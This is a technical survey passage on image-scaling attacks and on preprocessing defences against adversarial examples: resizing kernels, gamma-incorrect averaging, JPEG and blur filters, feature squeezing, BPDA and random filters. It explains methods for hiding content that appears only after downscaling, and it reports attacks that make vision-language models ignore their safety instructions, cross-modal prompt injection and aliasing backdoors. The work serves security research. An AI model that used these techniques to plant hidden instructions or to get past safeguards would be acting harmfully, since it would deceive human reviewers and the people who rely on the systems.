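TensorFlow 2 has an anti-aliasing switch, which Parmar and colleagues found was off by default. Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, has one too. Before version 0.17, its resizing command smoothed Pillow images by default but not images already converted to tensors, PyTorch's arrays of numbers. Version 0.17 made smoothing the default for tensors too.

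| Resizing function | Default algorithm | Does the kernel widen with the ratio by default? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Bilinear | No |
| Pillow | Bicubic | Yes |
| Torchvision | Bilinear | Yes, from version 0.17 |
| TensorFlow 2 | Bilinear | No, unless the developer turns on anti-aliasing |

A safe default for resizing doesn't protect other image transformations. Pillow's bilinear filter widens for resizing, but for other transformations, such as rotating or warping, it uses a fixed block of 2 by 2 pixels, and the bicubic filter uses a fixed block of 4 by 4. OpenCV's general warping function doesn't support area scaling, and its function for correcting lens distortion uses bilinear interpolation. A program that straightens and shrinks a wide-angle camera image in one step may therefore skip pixels even if its developer chose the resizing function carefully.

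Documentation can also steer developers away from the filter that is hardest to attack. Pillow rates its filters by how good ordinary pictures look after downscaling. Pillow's version of area scaling, called "box", gets one star out of four, while Lanczos gets four.

### How much the libraries differ on the same photographs

Parmar and colleagues measured the effect of these choices on ordinary photographs. They shrank a set of face photographs from 1024 by 1024 pixels to 299 by 299 in several ways and compared each version with Pillow's bicubic output. One measure was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of features that the Inception V3 network extracts from two sets of images. The FID between identical sets is 0.

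| Method | FID from Pillow bicubic | PSNR against Pillow bicubic |
|---|---|---|
| Pillow bilinear | 0.64 | 45.7 dB |
| TensorFlow bilinear | 4.34 | 37.7 dB |
| PyTorch bilinear | 4.36 | 37.7 dB |
| Nearest-neighbour | 7.43 | 35.2 dB |

Widening the kernel mattered much more than the choice of kernel. The gap of 37.7 decibels corresponds to a typical difference of only about three brightness levels per pixel, yet it changed the network's features substantially. Faces made by the image generator StyleGAN2 scored 2.98 against real ones when the researchers resized both sets with Pillow's bicubic filter. By this measure, real photographs resized by PyTorch were further from the same photographs resized by Pillow than generated faces were from real ones.

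Rounding and clipping to 8-bit values changed the FID by less than 0.01, so they explain almost none of this.

The results show that two systems described as using "bilinear scaling" can give a model noticeably different inputs even without an attacker, so a security test of one library doesn't apply to another. However, the test used harmless photographs at a ratio of about 3.4, and FID was designed to judge image generators, not to measure security.

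### Averaging the wrong numbers

All the filters so far average the numbers stored in the file. Those numbers are not proportional to light. Nearly all ordinary image files use an encoding called sRGB, which reserves more of the 256 levels for dark tones, where eyes are more sensitive to small differences. Except in the darkest tones, a stored value v makes a screen emit this fraction of its maximum light:

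light = ((v / 255 + 0.055) / 1.055)^2.4

The forum thread *What is the gamma encoding and why are my color computations wrong?* gives this formula and its inverse as short programs. The difference matters for fine patterns, such as a checkerboard of black (0) and white (255) pixels, which emits half the maximum light. From far enough away that the squares merge, it looks the same as a flat grey with a stored value of 188. But averaging the stored values gives 127.5, which rounds to 128, and a flat area of 128 emits only about 22% of the maximum light, as Team Ten's *Gamma Correction in Computer Graphics* notes.

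| Fine pattern | Flat grey that it resembles from a distance | Average of the stored values |
|---|---|---|
| Half the pixels at 0, half at 255 | 188 | 128 |
| One pixel in four at 255, the rest at 0 | 137 | 64 |
| Half the pixels at 100, half at 240 | 187 | 170 |

No pattern can produce a gap much larger than the 73 levels in the second row. The average of the stored values is never brighter than the grey a distant viewer sees, because the curve that converts stored values to light gets steeper as the values rise.

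This lets an attacker hide an insertion even when the software uses area scaling. The attacker fills the background with flat grey 188 and draws letters in a black and white checkerboard. A distant viewer sees an even grey, while the model receives letters at 128 on a background of 188. Swapping the two fills produces light letters on a dark background.

The minimum-change formula still holds here. Replacing grey 188 with the checkerboard changes the pixels by a root-mean-square of about 141 levels, far more than the 60 that the formula requires for a 60-level shift. The altered area has a PSNR of about 5 decibels, which is very poor. The viewer still misses the change because the eye averages light, while PSNR compares stored values. This is another case of a distance measure that doesn't match human judgement.

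The trick depends on the squares being too small to see. If a 512-pixel-wide image spans 20 degrees of the field of view, a one-pixel checkerboard repeats about 13 times per degree, and anyone with normal sight would notice the texture. If the image is 2,688 pixels wide and spans the same angle, the pattern repeats 67 times per degree, beyond the limit of roughly 60 for very good eyesight. A viewer who zooms in would still see it. Neither of Quiring and colleagues' attacks on area scaling worked this way.

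Downscaling can also make visible content disappear. A checkerboard of 0 and 255 and a flat area of 128 look very different from a distance but have the same average, so a picture drawn in those two fills disappears when software averages stored values. The programmer Eric Brasseur built a well-known test image on this principle for his article *Gamma error in picture scaling*. The Slashdot discussion *Scaling Algorithm Bug In Gimp, Photoshop, Others* quotes him as saying that the image, at half size, becomes a grey rectangle in Opera and some versions of Internet Explorer, and turns pink or green in several other browsers.

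The remedy is to convert the stored values to light, average them, and convert the result back. Both the checkerboard and flat grey 188 then come out as 188. Few programs do this automatically:

- The resizing tool imageworsener does it by default, according to *Gamma-Correct Image Upsampling* (2025).
- ImageMagick assumes that a typical file uses sRGB and suggests converting it to linear values before heavy operations, with resizing as its example. The user has to request the conversion.
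- Pillow and OpenCV average whatever numbers the program passes to them, so the developer has to convert the image before and after resizing.
- FFmpeg 2.8.6, a video tool, failed Brasseur's test when Rabbitson (2016), in *Apparently the ffmpeg software scaler "sucks"*, tried it.

Sources disagree about whether browsers resize images correctly. *Gamma-Correct Image Upsampling* reports that the major browsers corrected their downsampling long ago but still enlarge images incorrectly. According to the forum thread, browsers scale the stored values directly both when shrinking and when enlarging images. This affects security because the person checking an image often sees a version that a browser has resized. If the browser makes the same error as the model's software, the checkerboard letters also darken for the viewer and are no longer hidden.

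Linear averaging isn't always an improvement. According to Nine Degrees Below, a digital photography site, Brasseur's article is right that linear averaging gives better results for shrinking images but a little misleading about enlarging, where perceptually spaced values can give smoother results. Switching to linear averaging also changes the brightness of fine texture in the model's input, so a model trained on the old version may need retesting.

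### A good filter in a bad chain

An image may pass through several programs before it reaches a model, and the last filter can use only the information that the earlier steps kept. Two linear steps, M₁ followed by M₂, combine into a single downsampler, M₂M₁, so an attacker can apply the minimum-change formula to it.

Suppose the first step reduces a row of 16 pixels to four by keeping every fourth pixel, and the second reduces those four to two by averaging neighbouring pairs. The second step is proper area scaling, but each final pixel is the average of just two source pixels, and the other 12 have no effect. Setting the four kept pixels to black makes the output black, however bright the rest of the row is. A developer who inspected only the second step would wrongly conclude that the system was safe.

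JPEG decoding can add a downsampling step that developers don't notice. The format divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores each block as a set of patterns, from a flat average to fine texture. To save time, many decoders can rebuild the image at a reduced size from the coarser patterns alone. At one-eighth size, each block becomes one pixel with the block's average value, as in area scaling.

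Decoding a JPEG at reduced size can still leave an image open to attack, because it changes the ratio for the next scaling step. For example, if a model accepts images 224 pixels wide, decoding a 5,376-pixel-wide JPEG at one-eighth size gives 672 pixels, which leaves a ratio of 3. In the version that Quiring and colleagues examined, OpenCV's default behaved like nearest-neighbour scaling at odd ratios, so it would read only one in nine of the reduced pixels. An attacker could therefore control the output by altering one in nine of the JPEG's 8×8 blocks. Shifting the output by 100 levels would require a root-mean-square change of 33 levels, compared with 100 if area scaling were used throughout.

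Cameras process images before any software opens the file. *Adversarial RAW* describes the usual sequence, in which the camera corrects the sensor values for the colour of the light, fills in the missing colours at each pixel, removes noise, adjusts tones and compresses the result. The attack has to still work after these steps. If the attacker can compute how each output pixel depends on the raw data, they gradually adjust that data so that the finished photograph comes closer to meeting both conditions for an image-scaling attack. If the camera's processing is secret, the attacker first trains a neural network to imitate it.

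An attacker would need access to the raw data inside the device or in a raw file, which is harder to get than permission to upload a picture. Because the camera's output is an ordinary attack image, area scaling afterwards should make the attack as difficult as any other. The attack mainly matters to developers who check the final image files for tampering and trust the camera's output.

Many convolutional networks also downsample inside the model, using layers with a stride of 2, which compute a result only at every second position in each direction. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, some of these layers have kernels one position wide, so they ignore three positions in four. Parmar and colleagues recount that network designers once averaged neighbouring values before subsampling, then switched to methods that performed better in tests. They add that more recent work has found ways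 to restore anti-aliasing without losing performance.

A filter in front of the network can't prevent aliasing inside it. Even a perfectly filtered 224-pixel input can contain patterns of up to 112 cycles per image. If the first layer reduces it to 112 positions across, the result can hold only 56 cycles, so everything between 56 and 112 can alias. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Aliasing Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, exploited aliasing in strided layers to steer an ordinary input towards internal values of the attacker's choice. The weakness carried over to models that other developers built from the affected one. Unlike an image-scaling attack, this attack depends on the particular network.

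### Sound

Resampling audio raises the same problem. In a talk at Black Hat Europe in 2025, Trail of Bits listed audio transformations among the preprocessing steps that attackers could exploit. Suppose a speech recogniser takes 16,000 samples per second and a recording has 48,000. Keeping every third sample without filtering turns a tone of 20,000 hertz, which hardly any adult can hear, into a false tone of 4,000 hertz, well within the range of speech. A low-pass filter with a cut-off below 8,000 hertz would remove the original tone before sampling, but it would leave a quiet voice below the cut-off that is masked by louder sounds, just as an ideal image filter leaves the coarse picture in a hybrid image.

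### What stronger smoothing costs

Fine print is usually lost first. A black line one pixel wide on a white page differs from its background by 255 levels. Area scaling at a ratio of 4 reduces the difference to 64, and a ratio of 8 reduces it to 32. Nearby strokes in a small letter also blend together.

But skipping the filter doesn't preserve the text. Nearest-neighbour scaling at a ratio of 4 would keep about one such line in four at full contrast and lose the rest, leaving broken letters. Parmar and colleagues shrank photographs and then enlarged them again. The results were closer to the originals when the kernel used for shrinking widened with the ratio, and the advantage was clearest at a factor of 64. Up to the Nyquist limit, then, a suitable filter keeps more useful information than no filter.

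Filters lose useful detail when they smooth more than the sampling requires. Pillow's bilinear filter removes most of the pattern that causes aliasing in the first table, but it keeps only 81% of a pattern that the small image could have held in full, compared with 91% for area scaling. Lanczos keeps more of the useful detail but causes ringing. It is also the slowest, with one star out of five for performance in Pillow's ratings, compared with four for box and five for nearest-neighbour.

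Besides causing the small loss of accuracy that Lohn measured, a filter can change what a model learns. Parmar and colleagues trained StyleGAN2 on the same faces shrunk to 256 pixels by different methods, then scored each generator against its own training images. The average FID (lower is better) was 4.82 after nearest-neighbour scaling and 6.21 after Pillow's bicubic filter. They suspect that the filtered faces were harder to imitate because they retained more of the original detail.

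## Blurring and compression against adversarial examples

Blurring, rounding and compression remove small, fine changes to an image, so developers have tried them against both image-scaling attacks and adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to make a model err. A filter that defeats image-scaling attacks gives the model a small image that fairly represents the large one. The model may still misread that image, so the same filter may provide almost no protection against adversarial examples.

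Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a model multiplies each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 greyscale image by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, adds the results, and classifies the image by the total. Raising or lowering each pixel at random by 8 levels typically moves the total by about 18. If an attacker instead raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, the total rises by about 4,014. Neural networks are more complicated, but they also combine many inputs, and an attacker can choose many small changes that shift the output in the same direction.

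### A filter and a model make another model

Let f be the filter and let g now stand for the model. The system's output for an image x is g(f(x)). Because both parts are fixed, together they form a single model that takes unfiltered images. The usual methods for attacking a model work on this combination, so the attacker doesn't have to defeat the filter and the model separately.

Most of these methods use the gradient, which measures how much the model's score for a wrong answer would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The attacker changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the score, recomputes the gradient and repeats. A filter adds one step to the gradient calculation. If the filter is linear, with matrix M, the attacker multiplies the gradient for the filtered image by Mᵀ to get the gradient for the unfiltered image.

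This limits what a proof about the filter can achieve. Rounding each brightness value down to an even number met the earlier definition of a secure step because it can add only about one level to a hidden change. But the definition doesn't specify how large an output change can be and still be harmless. If a model changes its answer when pixels change by two levels, a filter that lets two-level changes through meets the definition but doesn't protect that system.

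### How an 8-level change survives averaging

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) tested several defences against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 brightness levels. They treated images that differ this little as visually identical.

Suppose an attacker has found a change of this size that fools a model on a 224 by 224 image, and the system uses area scaling at a ratio of 4. The attacker copies the change for each small pixel to all 16 pixels in its block. For one row of a block, that might look like this:

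| | Brightness values | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Original row | 100, 110, 130, 140 | 120 |
| Altered row | 108, 118, 138, 148 | 128 |

If an attacker raises every pixel in a block by 8, the block's average also rises by exactly 8. Averaging doesn't cancel the changes because they are all in the same direction, and rounding doesn't remove the shift because it is a whole number. The only obstacle is the maximum brightness of 255, which prevents a pixel at 252 from rising by 8, but the attacker can often compensate by raising other pixels in the block further.

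With nearest-neighbour scaling, the attacker would have to change only one pixel in 16, for a root-mean-square change of 2 levels instead of 8. Area scaling removes that advantage but makes the attack no harder than attacking the small image directly. Wide, overlapping kernels can require a somewhat larger change. In the earlier example with Pillow's bilinear filter, moving two neighbouring outputs by 8 levels in opposite directions would take a root-mean-square change of about 11.

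The minimum-change formula therefore implies that area scaling exposes an attack that replaces a photograph but does little to expose an adversarial example. Replacing a photograph means changing many output pixels by something like 100 levels, and area scaling makes that change visible to the viewer. An adversarial example may need a change of only 8 levels, which the viewer is unlikely to notice.

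### Feature squeezing

Feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi proposed in *Feature Squeezing* (2017), is one of the best-known attempts to filter out adversarial examples. They reasoned that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs and that the extra detail gives attackers more ways to create adversarial examples.

The two main squeezers tried were colour-depth reduction and median smoothing. Colour-depth reduction rounds each brightness value to one of a few levels (16 at four bits, or just black and white at one bit) and is meant to erase small changes to many pixels. Median smoothing runs a median filter over the whole image and is meant to erase large changes to a few pixels.

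The tests covered handwritten digits (MNIST), tiny colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet), with up to eleven attacks on each. The attacker knew everything about the model but did not know about the filter. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on attacked images, with its accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

| Images | No filter | Reduced colour depth | Median, 2 by 2 |
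|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 13.0% (99.4%) | 62.7% (99.3%), at one bit | 48.1% (99.3%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.3% (94.8%) | 44.8% (93.1%), at four bits | 77.3% (89.3%) |
| ImageNet | 2.8% (69.7%) | 52.1% (68.0%), at four bits | 68.1% (65.4%) |

Despite these gains, Xu and colleagues did not recommend a squeezer as a defence by itself, and they described an image that would defeat one. Every pixel is close to mid-grey, some at 125 and others at 130, so a person sees plain grey. Rounding to one bit turns 125 black and 130 white, revealing whatever black-and-white picture the attacker has hidden, without any resizing.

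Their actual proposal was a detector that runs the model on the original image and on squeezed copies, then adds up the differences between the predicted probabilities. It rejects the image if the total, which lies between 0 and 2, exceeds a threshold. The best detectors caught 98% of successful attacks on MNIST, 85% on CIFAR-10 and 86% on ImageNet, while wrongly rejecting 4%, 5% and 8% of ordinary images. The detectors did worst against some of the oldest and simplest attacks. The single-step fast gradient sign method evaded the CIFAR-10 detector about four times in five. The researchers suspected that these cruder attacks change the image by more than the squeezers can undo.

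### When the attacker knows about the filter

In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) attacked the squeezers and an earlier version of the detector with full knowledge of both. They treated the median filter as part of the classifier. Colour-depth reduction gives no useful gradient, so they left it out of the search, checked whether each intermediate image still fooled the classifier after rounding, and restarted from several random points.

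Their attacks succeeded on every image in all the cases below. The table converts the average change they needed into root-mean-square brightness levels.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13 levels | 1.0 level |
| Median filter (3 by 3 for MNIST, 2 by 2 for CIFAR-10) | 12 levels | 0.9 levels |
| Reduced colour depth (one bit for MNIST, three for CIFAR-10) | 35 levels | 4.3 levels |
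| Combined detector | 43 levels | 2.8 levels |

The median filter made no difference against an attacker who knew about it. A larger 5 by 5 filter halved the change needed to fool the model on MNIST, to about 6 levels. Putting a filter in front of a model creates a different model, which may be easier to fool than the original.

Rounding meant that attacks required larger changes, but on the colour photographs these changes were still tiny. The figures are also upper limits on the change needed, because the search was imperfect and may have missed images with smaller changes. An image that gets past the combined detector should usually fool the classifier on the rounded copy too, so beating the detector should not be much easier than beating rounding alone. Yet the CIFAR-10 figure is lower for the detector, which suggests that the attack on rounding missed successful images with smaller changes.

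He and colleagues also combined three detectors that other groups had designed separately, but this helped little. The change needed to fool the combination on CIFAR-10 rose by about 60% but stayed below one brightness level. Images made to fool one detector often fooled the others.

Xu and colleagues replied by running the same attack on their newer MNIST detector, which used a much stricter threshold. The attack succeeded on 68% of the images when any wrong label counted as success, but it often produced unrecognisable digits. The success rate fell to 1% when the researchers limited the change at each pixel to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

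The objection to unrecognisable images is fair, but the 68% figure is a reason to doubt the test. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change an image without limit should succeed every time, so a lower success rate means the search is getting stuck. Here, the attacker could replace the whole image with an ordinary picture of another digit, which the detector would accept about 96% of the time. An attack that misses such solutions when changes are unlimited is poor evidence of what is possible when they are limited. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) later reported that stronger settings of existing attacks got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

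### When rounding helps

Rounding works best when ordinary images have few pixels near a cutoff. Most pixels in a scanned digit, for example, are nearly black or white. Xu and colleagues note that with a cutoff of 0.5, a change of 0.3 can't flip a pixel that starts below 0.2 or above 0.8. One-bit rounding erases the change at those pixels and barely reduces the classifier's accuracy.

Photographs contain every shade between black and white. Rounding them to three bits leaves permitted values about 36 apart on the 0-to-255 scale, with cutoffs midway between them. If an attacker brightens every pixel by 8 and the original values are spread evenly, only the pixels within 8 below a cutoff will cross it. These are about 22% of the pixels, but each jumps by 36, so the average shift is 8, the same as without rounding. At four bits, the permitted values are 17 apart and 47% of the pixels cross a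 cutoff, so the average shift is again 8.

When pixel values are evenly spread, rounding concentrates the attacker's change in fewer pixels and makes it larger there, without shrinking it on average. The attacker can also leave the other pixels alone, since altering them has no effect. But the source image determines which pixels lie near a cutoff, so the model receives a rough, speckled version of the intended pattern. This may be part of the reason three-bit rounding made attacks harder on CIFAR-10.

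A defender could try to place the cutoffs at brightness values that ordinary images rarely contain. A page of black print has a wide gap between ink and paper, but a photograph of a face or a cloudy sky does not. Using fewer levels doesn't solve the problem either, because it removes shading the classifier needs. One bit per colour channel, for example, leaves only eight colours.

### Filters that hide the gradient

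Later defences tried to make the gradient itself useless. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested five operations on ImageNet photographs:

- cropping and rescaling, with the model's predictions averaged over 30 random crops
- rounding to three bits
- JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100
- total variation minimisation, which keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the simplest image consistent with them
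- quilting, which reassembles the picture from a library of a million small patches taken from clean photographs

JPEG compression also rounds values. It describes each 8 by 8 block of pixels as a mixture of patterns, from flat to finely textured, and rounds the strength of each pattern. Quilting is the most drastic method, because it builds the final image entirely from pixels the attacker never touched.

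Without a defence, the attacks fooled the ResNet-50 classifier in nearly all cases. Averaging over crops restored the right answer for 40% to 60% of attacked images, and total variation minimisation and quilting did so for 30% to 40%. The classifier's 76% accuracy on clean images was the upper limit for any defence. The researchers expected total variation minimisation and quilting to also resist attackers who knew the defence, because their operations are random and have no usable gradient. But the attacker in these tests knew only the model.

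Athalye and colleagues showed how an attacker can manage without the filter's gradient. Their method, backward pass differentiable approximation, relies on the fact that such a filter returns an image much like its input. The attacker repeats four steps:

1. Run the current image through the real filter.
2. Run the result through the model.
3. Compute the model's gradient at the filtered image.
4. Apply that gradient to the unfiltered image, as though the filter had done nothing.

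Three-bit rounding turns a pixel of brightness 100 into 109. Darkening the pixel by one level doesn't change the output, so the true gradient is zero and an ordinary attack stops. An attacker using the approximate gradient can still see that a darker pixel would help, and keeps going. At 91 the pixel crosses the cutoff and the output drops to 73, so a change of 9 levels in the input becomes a change of 36 in the output.

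The approximation is wrong at almost every step, but its average over many steps points in a useful direction. The attacker can't use it in the first two steps, because the researchers found that replacing a filter with a smooth approximation throughout made the attack much weaker or stopped it working. For filters that are also random, the attacker averages over many random draws.

This attack reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0% despite the transformations of Guo, Rana and colleagues, with an average change of little more than one brightness level. The test was also harder than the original, because the attacker had to make the classifier produce a particular wrong label chosen at random.

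Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the same 2018 conference, including these transformations. Seven depended on hiding the gradient, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one in part. The defence that held up best on CIFAR-10 trained the model on attacked images and did not preprocess the input. The model kept 47% accuracy against changes of up to 8 levels.

### Changes that a blur keeps

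A blur is the easiest filter to attack because it has a usable gradient. A blur f is also linear, so f(x + Δ) = f(x) + f(Δ) for an image x and an attacker's change Δ. It therefore weakens fine patterns and preserves coarse ones in both the image and the change.

A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of one pixel has these effects:

| Pattern repeats every | Strength after the blur | Change needed to deliver 8 levels |
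|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | Less than 1% | Over 1,000 levels, which is impossible |
| 4 pixels | 29% | 27 levels |
| 8 pixels | 73% | 11 levels |
| 16 pixels | 93% | 8.6 levels |

An attacker who knows about the blur will therefore look for a change made of broad, smooth patterns, known as a low-frequency adversarial example. A gradient-based search does this automatically, because the Mᵀ in the combined gradient suppresses the fine patterns that the blur would remove. The attack works only if the model is sensitive to coarse patterns, but every useful model is to some degree, because coarse patterns carry the shapes of objects. Whether the attack needs a coarse change of 8 levels or 20 depends on the model, not the blur.

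A heavier blur also weakens coarser changes, but it weakens the image's shapes by the same proportion. The defender's best hope is that smooth changes are easier to see. An 8-level ripple around mid-grey has a luminance contrast of roughly 13%, about twenty times the faintest contrast that people in the earlier eyesight study could detect at the frequency they saw best. It would probably be visible in a clear sky, although busy texture could mask it.

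Work on a related problem supports the idea that filters fail against changes spread over many frequencies. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes a way for people to alter their images across the whole range of frequencies so that a model trained on them learns nothing useful. Even when the images were put through JPEG compression combined with a low-pass filter, models trained on them did little better than guessing across a wide range of compression levels. These changes act during training, so the result doesn't measure attacks on a finished model.

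### Attacking the downsampler and the classifier together

An attacker can also combine the two weaknesses by using a vulnerable downsampler to hide an adversarial example instead of a second photograph. Gao and colleagues studied this attack in a setting where the attacker can submit images but see only the final label, as a customer of a commercial service might.

These attacks start with an image that the model already gets wrong and gradually move it closer to the original photograph while keeping the wrong label. To choose each step, the attacker adds random noise to the image many times and checks which versions change the label. This works badly on large images because most of the noise falls on pixels the downsampler ignores.

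The researchers' remedy, scaling-aware noise sampling, creates the noise at the small size and then projects it to full size. An exact projection would require solving a complete image-scaling attack for every sample, so they use a quick approximation. For a linear downsampler, this means multiplying the noise by Mᵀ, which places each change on the source pixels that the downsampler reads, in proportion to their weights. In a comparison on 50 images, the approximation worked almost as well as the exact projection.

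The main test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs of 672 by 672 pixels, which OpenCV's bilinear scaling reduced to 224 by 224 for a ResNet-50 classifier. The table shows the results for the HopSkipJump attack after 20,000 submissions per image. The paper divides each distance by the scaling ratio to make distances at the two image sizes comparable. One unit is roughly two-thirds of a brightness level.

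| What the attacker does | Median change | Success with a change of 1.0 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks the small image directly | 0.94 | 53% |
| Attacks the large image with ordinary noise | 0.82 | 60% |
| Attacks the large image with scaling-aware noise | 0.28 | 90% |
| Faces the median filter, without adapting to it | 2.31 | 34% |
| Faces the median filter, with an adapted gradient | 0.68 | 67% |

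The minimum-change formula predicts most of the gain. At odd whole-number ratios, this version of bilinear scaling copies one pixel from each block, so a ratio of 3 should cut the attacker's root-mean-square change to a third, and a ratio of 5 to a fifth. A second test, on photographs of faces, fits this prediction closely. The median change was 3.58 for an attack on the small image, 1.17 at a ratio of 3 (1.19 predicted) and 0.70 at a ratio of 5 (0.72 predicted).

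This advantage exists only if root-mean-square change is the right measure. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't reduce the largest change at any pixel, and the earlier limit on weighted averages rules out such a reduction.

The selective median filter, which had stopped every attempt to swap in a whole photograph, slowed this attack at first. Suppose a window contains the values 1, 2 and 3 and the attacker keeps raising the middle one. The median rises to 3 and then stops, so the search wastes effort on changes that have no effect. The researchers replaced the median, for the gradient calculation only, with a weighted average that leaves out the highest and lowest fifths of the values. The attack then needed less change than attacking the small image directly, so the filter had still not fixed the downsampler's weakness.

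Three detectors from *Decamouflage* also failed. One shrinks and re-enlarges an image, then measures the difference from the original. Another applies a minimum filter, and the third looks for unusual peaks in the image's frequencies. All three can detect a hidden photograph, but the much smaller changes in these images looked like ordinary variation.

Of the five defences tested, only a filter that replaces vulnerable pixels with random neighbours kept the large image from being easier to attack than the small one. On average, this filter gives every pixel equal weight, so it behaves like area scaling. In separate tests where the attacker had full access to the model, area scaling and Pillow's bilinear filter achieved the same result. This is what one would expect from copying an 8-level change across a block, and it leaves the model exactly as fragile as before.

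An attacker could also make an adversarial example for the small image first and then hide it with a standard image-scaling attack. This two-stage attack worked much less well than the joint attack, because such examples lie just across the boundary between two labels, and a slightly inexact copy can fall back on the correct side. Without a defence, the joint attack did better with 5,000 submissions than the two-stage attack did with 20,000.

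The joint attack also worked on Tencent's commercial image service. With 3,000 submissions per photograph, costing $1.18, 52% of the joint attacks succeeded without changing the photograph beyond a set limit, compared with 22% of attacks at the small size.

### Tests on recent models

Research on models that combine images and text has largely gone back to the simple filters, and the results resemble the early ones for classifiers. *Seeing No Evil* (2026) reports on images that cause the model Qwen-VL to disregard its safety instructions. The researchers applied ordinary transformations to the finished images:

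| Transformation | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 6% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 6% |
| Blur, 3 by 3 | 9% |
| Blur, 5 by 5 | 3% |
| Shrinking to 90% and enlarging again | 10% |
| Weak random noise | 91% |

Compression at quality 90, which few people would notice, stopped the attack as well as quality 50 did. The images were evidently tuned to one exact pipeline. Whoever made them left out the transformations, so the table shows how brittle these particular images are but is weak evidence about an attacker who includes JPEG or resizing in the calculation. Attackers have good reason to include resizing, because many deployed services resize uploads.

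Other tests found weaker protection. In *PDA* (2026), JPEG compression raised models' scores under attack from 0.25 to 0.51 on one benchmark and from 0.45 to 0.68 on another. Adding the paper's own text-side defence raised them to 0.61 and 0.77. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) reports attack success rates between 2% and 36% with JPEG compression, depending on the model attacked, the dataset and the model the researchers had designed the image for.

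Compression can also remove details that the protected model needs. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) examines this problem in detectors that distinguish generated images from real ones. JPEG compression at quality 90 or a slight blur helped a little against adversarial images. Stronger settings cancelled the benefit because the detectors depend on fine traces that compression removes along with the attack.

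*DRIFT* (2026) tests an attacker who knows about the compression. The attack uses a patch in the camera image to make a robot fail at its task. At JPEG quality 75 and above, it still ruined 75% to 100% of otherwise successful runs on two of the four sets of tasks. At quality 50, the attack succeeded only 2% of the time, and the robot could still do its tasks on clean images. When the attacker accounted for JPEG in computing the patch, the success rate rose to 28.7%.

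They conclude that compression is an easy way to reduce the risk but not a general defence, which seems right. Compression did weaken the attack, which stayed well below its undefended strength. But only one adaptive attack produced the 28.7% figure, and the true risk could be higher, since the history of feature squeezing and quilting suggests that later attacks may do better. For an operator deciding whether to rely on JPEG, 28.7% is still a more useful number than 2%.

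## Random and secret preprocessing

The argument that every lossy step is exploitable depends on the step being fixed and the attacker knowing what it does. A defender can therefore try choosing the filter at random for each image or keeping it secret.

### What a random choice can add

To attack ordinary nearest-neighbour scaling, an attacker needs to overwrite only the pixels that the downsampler keeps. Suppose instead that, at a scaling ratio of 4, the downsampler randomly picks one of the 16 positions in a 4×4 block for each image and uses that position in every block. Overwriting one position then works only one time in 16. To succeed every time, the attacker would have to overwrite all 16 positions, which replaces the entire source image.

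A 1 in 16 chance of success per submission is poor protection against an attacker who can keep trying, because 16 submissions give a 64% chance of at least one success. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) makes this point about random defences in general and advises designers to avoid randomness whenever possible. A system could derive its choice from a secret key and the uploaded file, so that the same file always gets the same treatment, but an attacker could still try again by changing one unimportant pixel.

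Making a separate random choice for every output pixel works better. About a sixteenth of the output then comes from the attacker's pixels, and this share barely varies between attempts because a 224 by 224 output involves 50,176 draws. The expected value of each output pixel is the plain average of its block, so the method is equivalent to area scaling with added noise.

Random pixel selection also has the limits of area scaling. If every pixel in a block is changed by the same 8 levels, the change survives whichever pixels the system selects. The low-frequency part of a hybrid image survives too.

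### The selective random filter

The selective random filter by Quiring and colleagues replaces each pixel that the downsampler reads with a random one from the surrounding window, so the work per pixel stays the same at any scaling ratio. Their selective median filter is identical except that it uses the median of the window.

After filtering, none of the previously successful attack images produced its target. The table shows how often VGG19 gave the same prediction as for the original photograph.

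| Algorithm after the random filter | Attack images | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 88.1% to 89.3% | 89.1% to 90.4% |
| Bicubic | 91.4% to 91.7% | 92.0% to 93.4% |
| Bilinear | 97.7% | 97.7% to 98.0% |

The median filter scored about 99% or more throughout. Since the two columns are nearly equal, most of the loss must come from the random filter's own noise rather than from traces of the attack. The ranking of the algorithms supports this. Nearest-neighbour scaling passes each random pixel straight to the output, while bilinear scaling can average four of them, which halves the noise. Bicubic scaling uses more pixels but weights them less evenly, so it removes less noise than bilinear scaling.

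The researchers calculate that an attacker would have to guess among 4 million combinations for a 200 by 200 output at a ratio of 5, multiplying 40,000 pixels by 100 choices each. But the choices are independent, so the true number has about 79,000 digits. Neither number measures security, because the attacker doesn't have to guess the combination. The researchers' own adaptive attack improves its odds by setting a share of the pixels in each window to the target value. It had to change a larger share than the roughly 40% that defeated the median filter. The researchers concluded that the changes were visible, although their volunteers judged only the images made to beat the median filter.

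### Random resizing and padding

Random filters have a longer history as a defence against adversarial examples. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) resized a 299 by 299 image to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position on a black canvas of 331 by 331. An image left at 299 pixels has 33 × 33 possible positions, while one resized to 330 pixels has only four. Across all sizes, there are 12,528 combinations of size and position.

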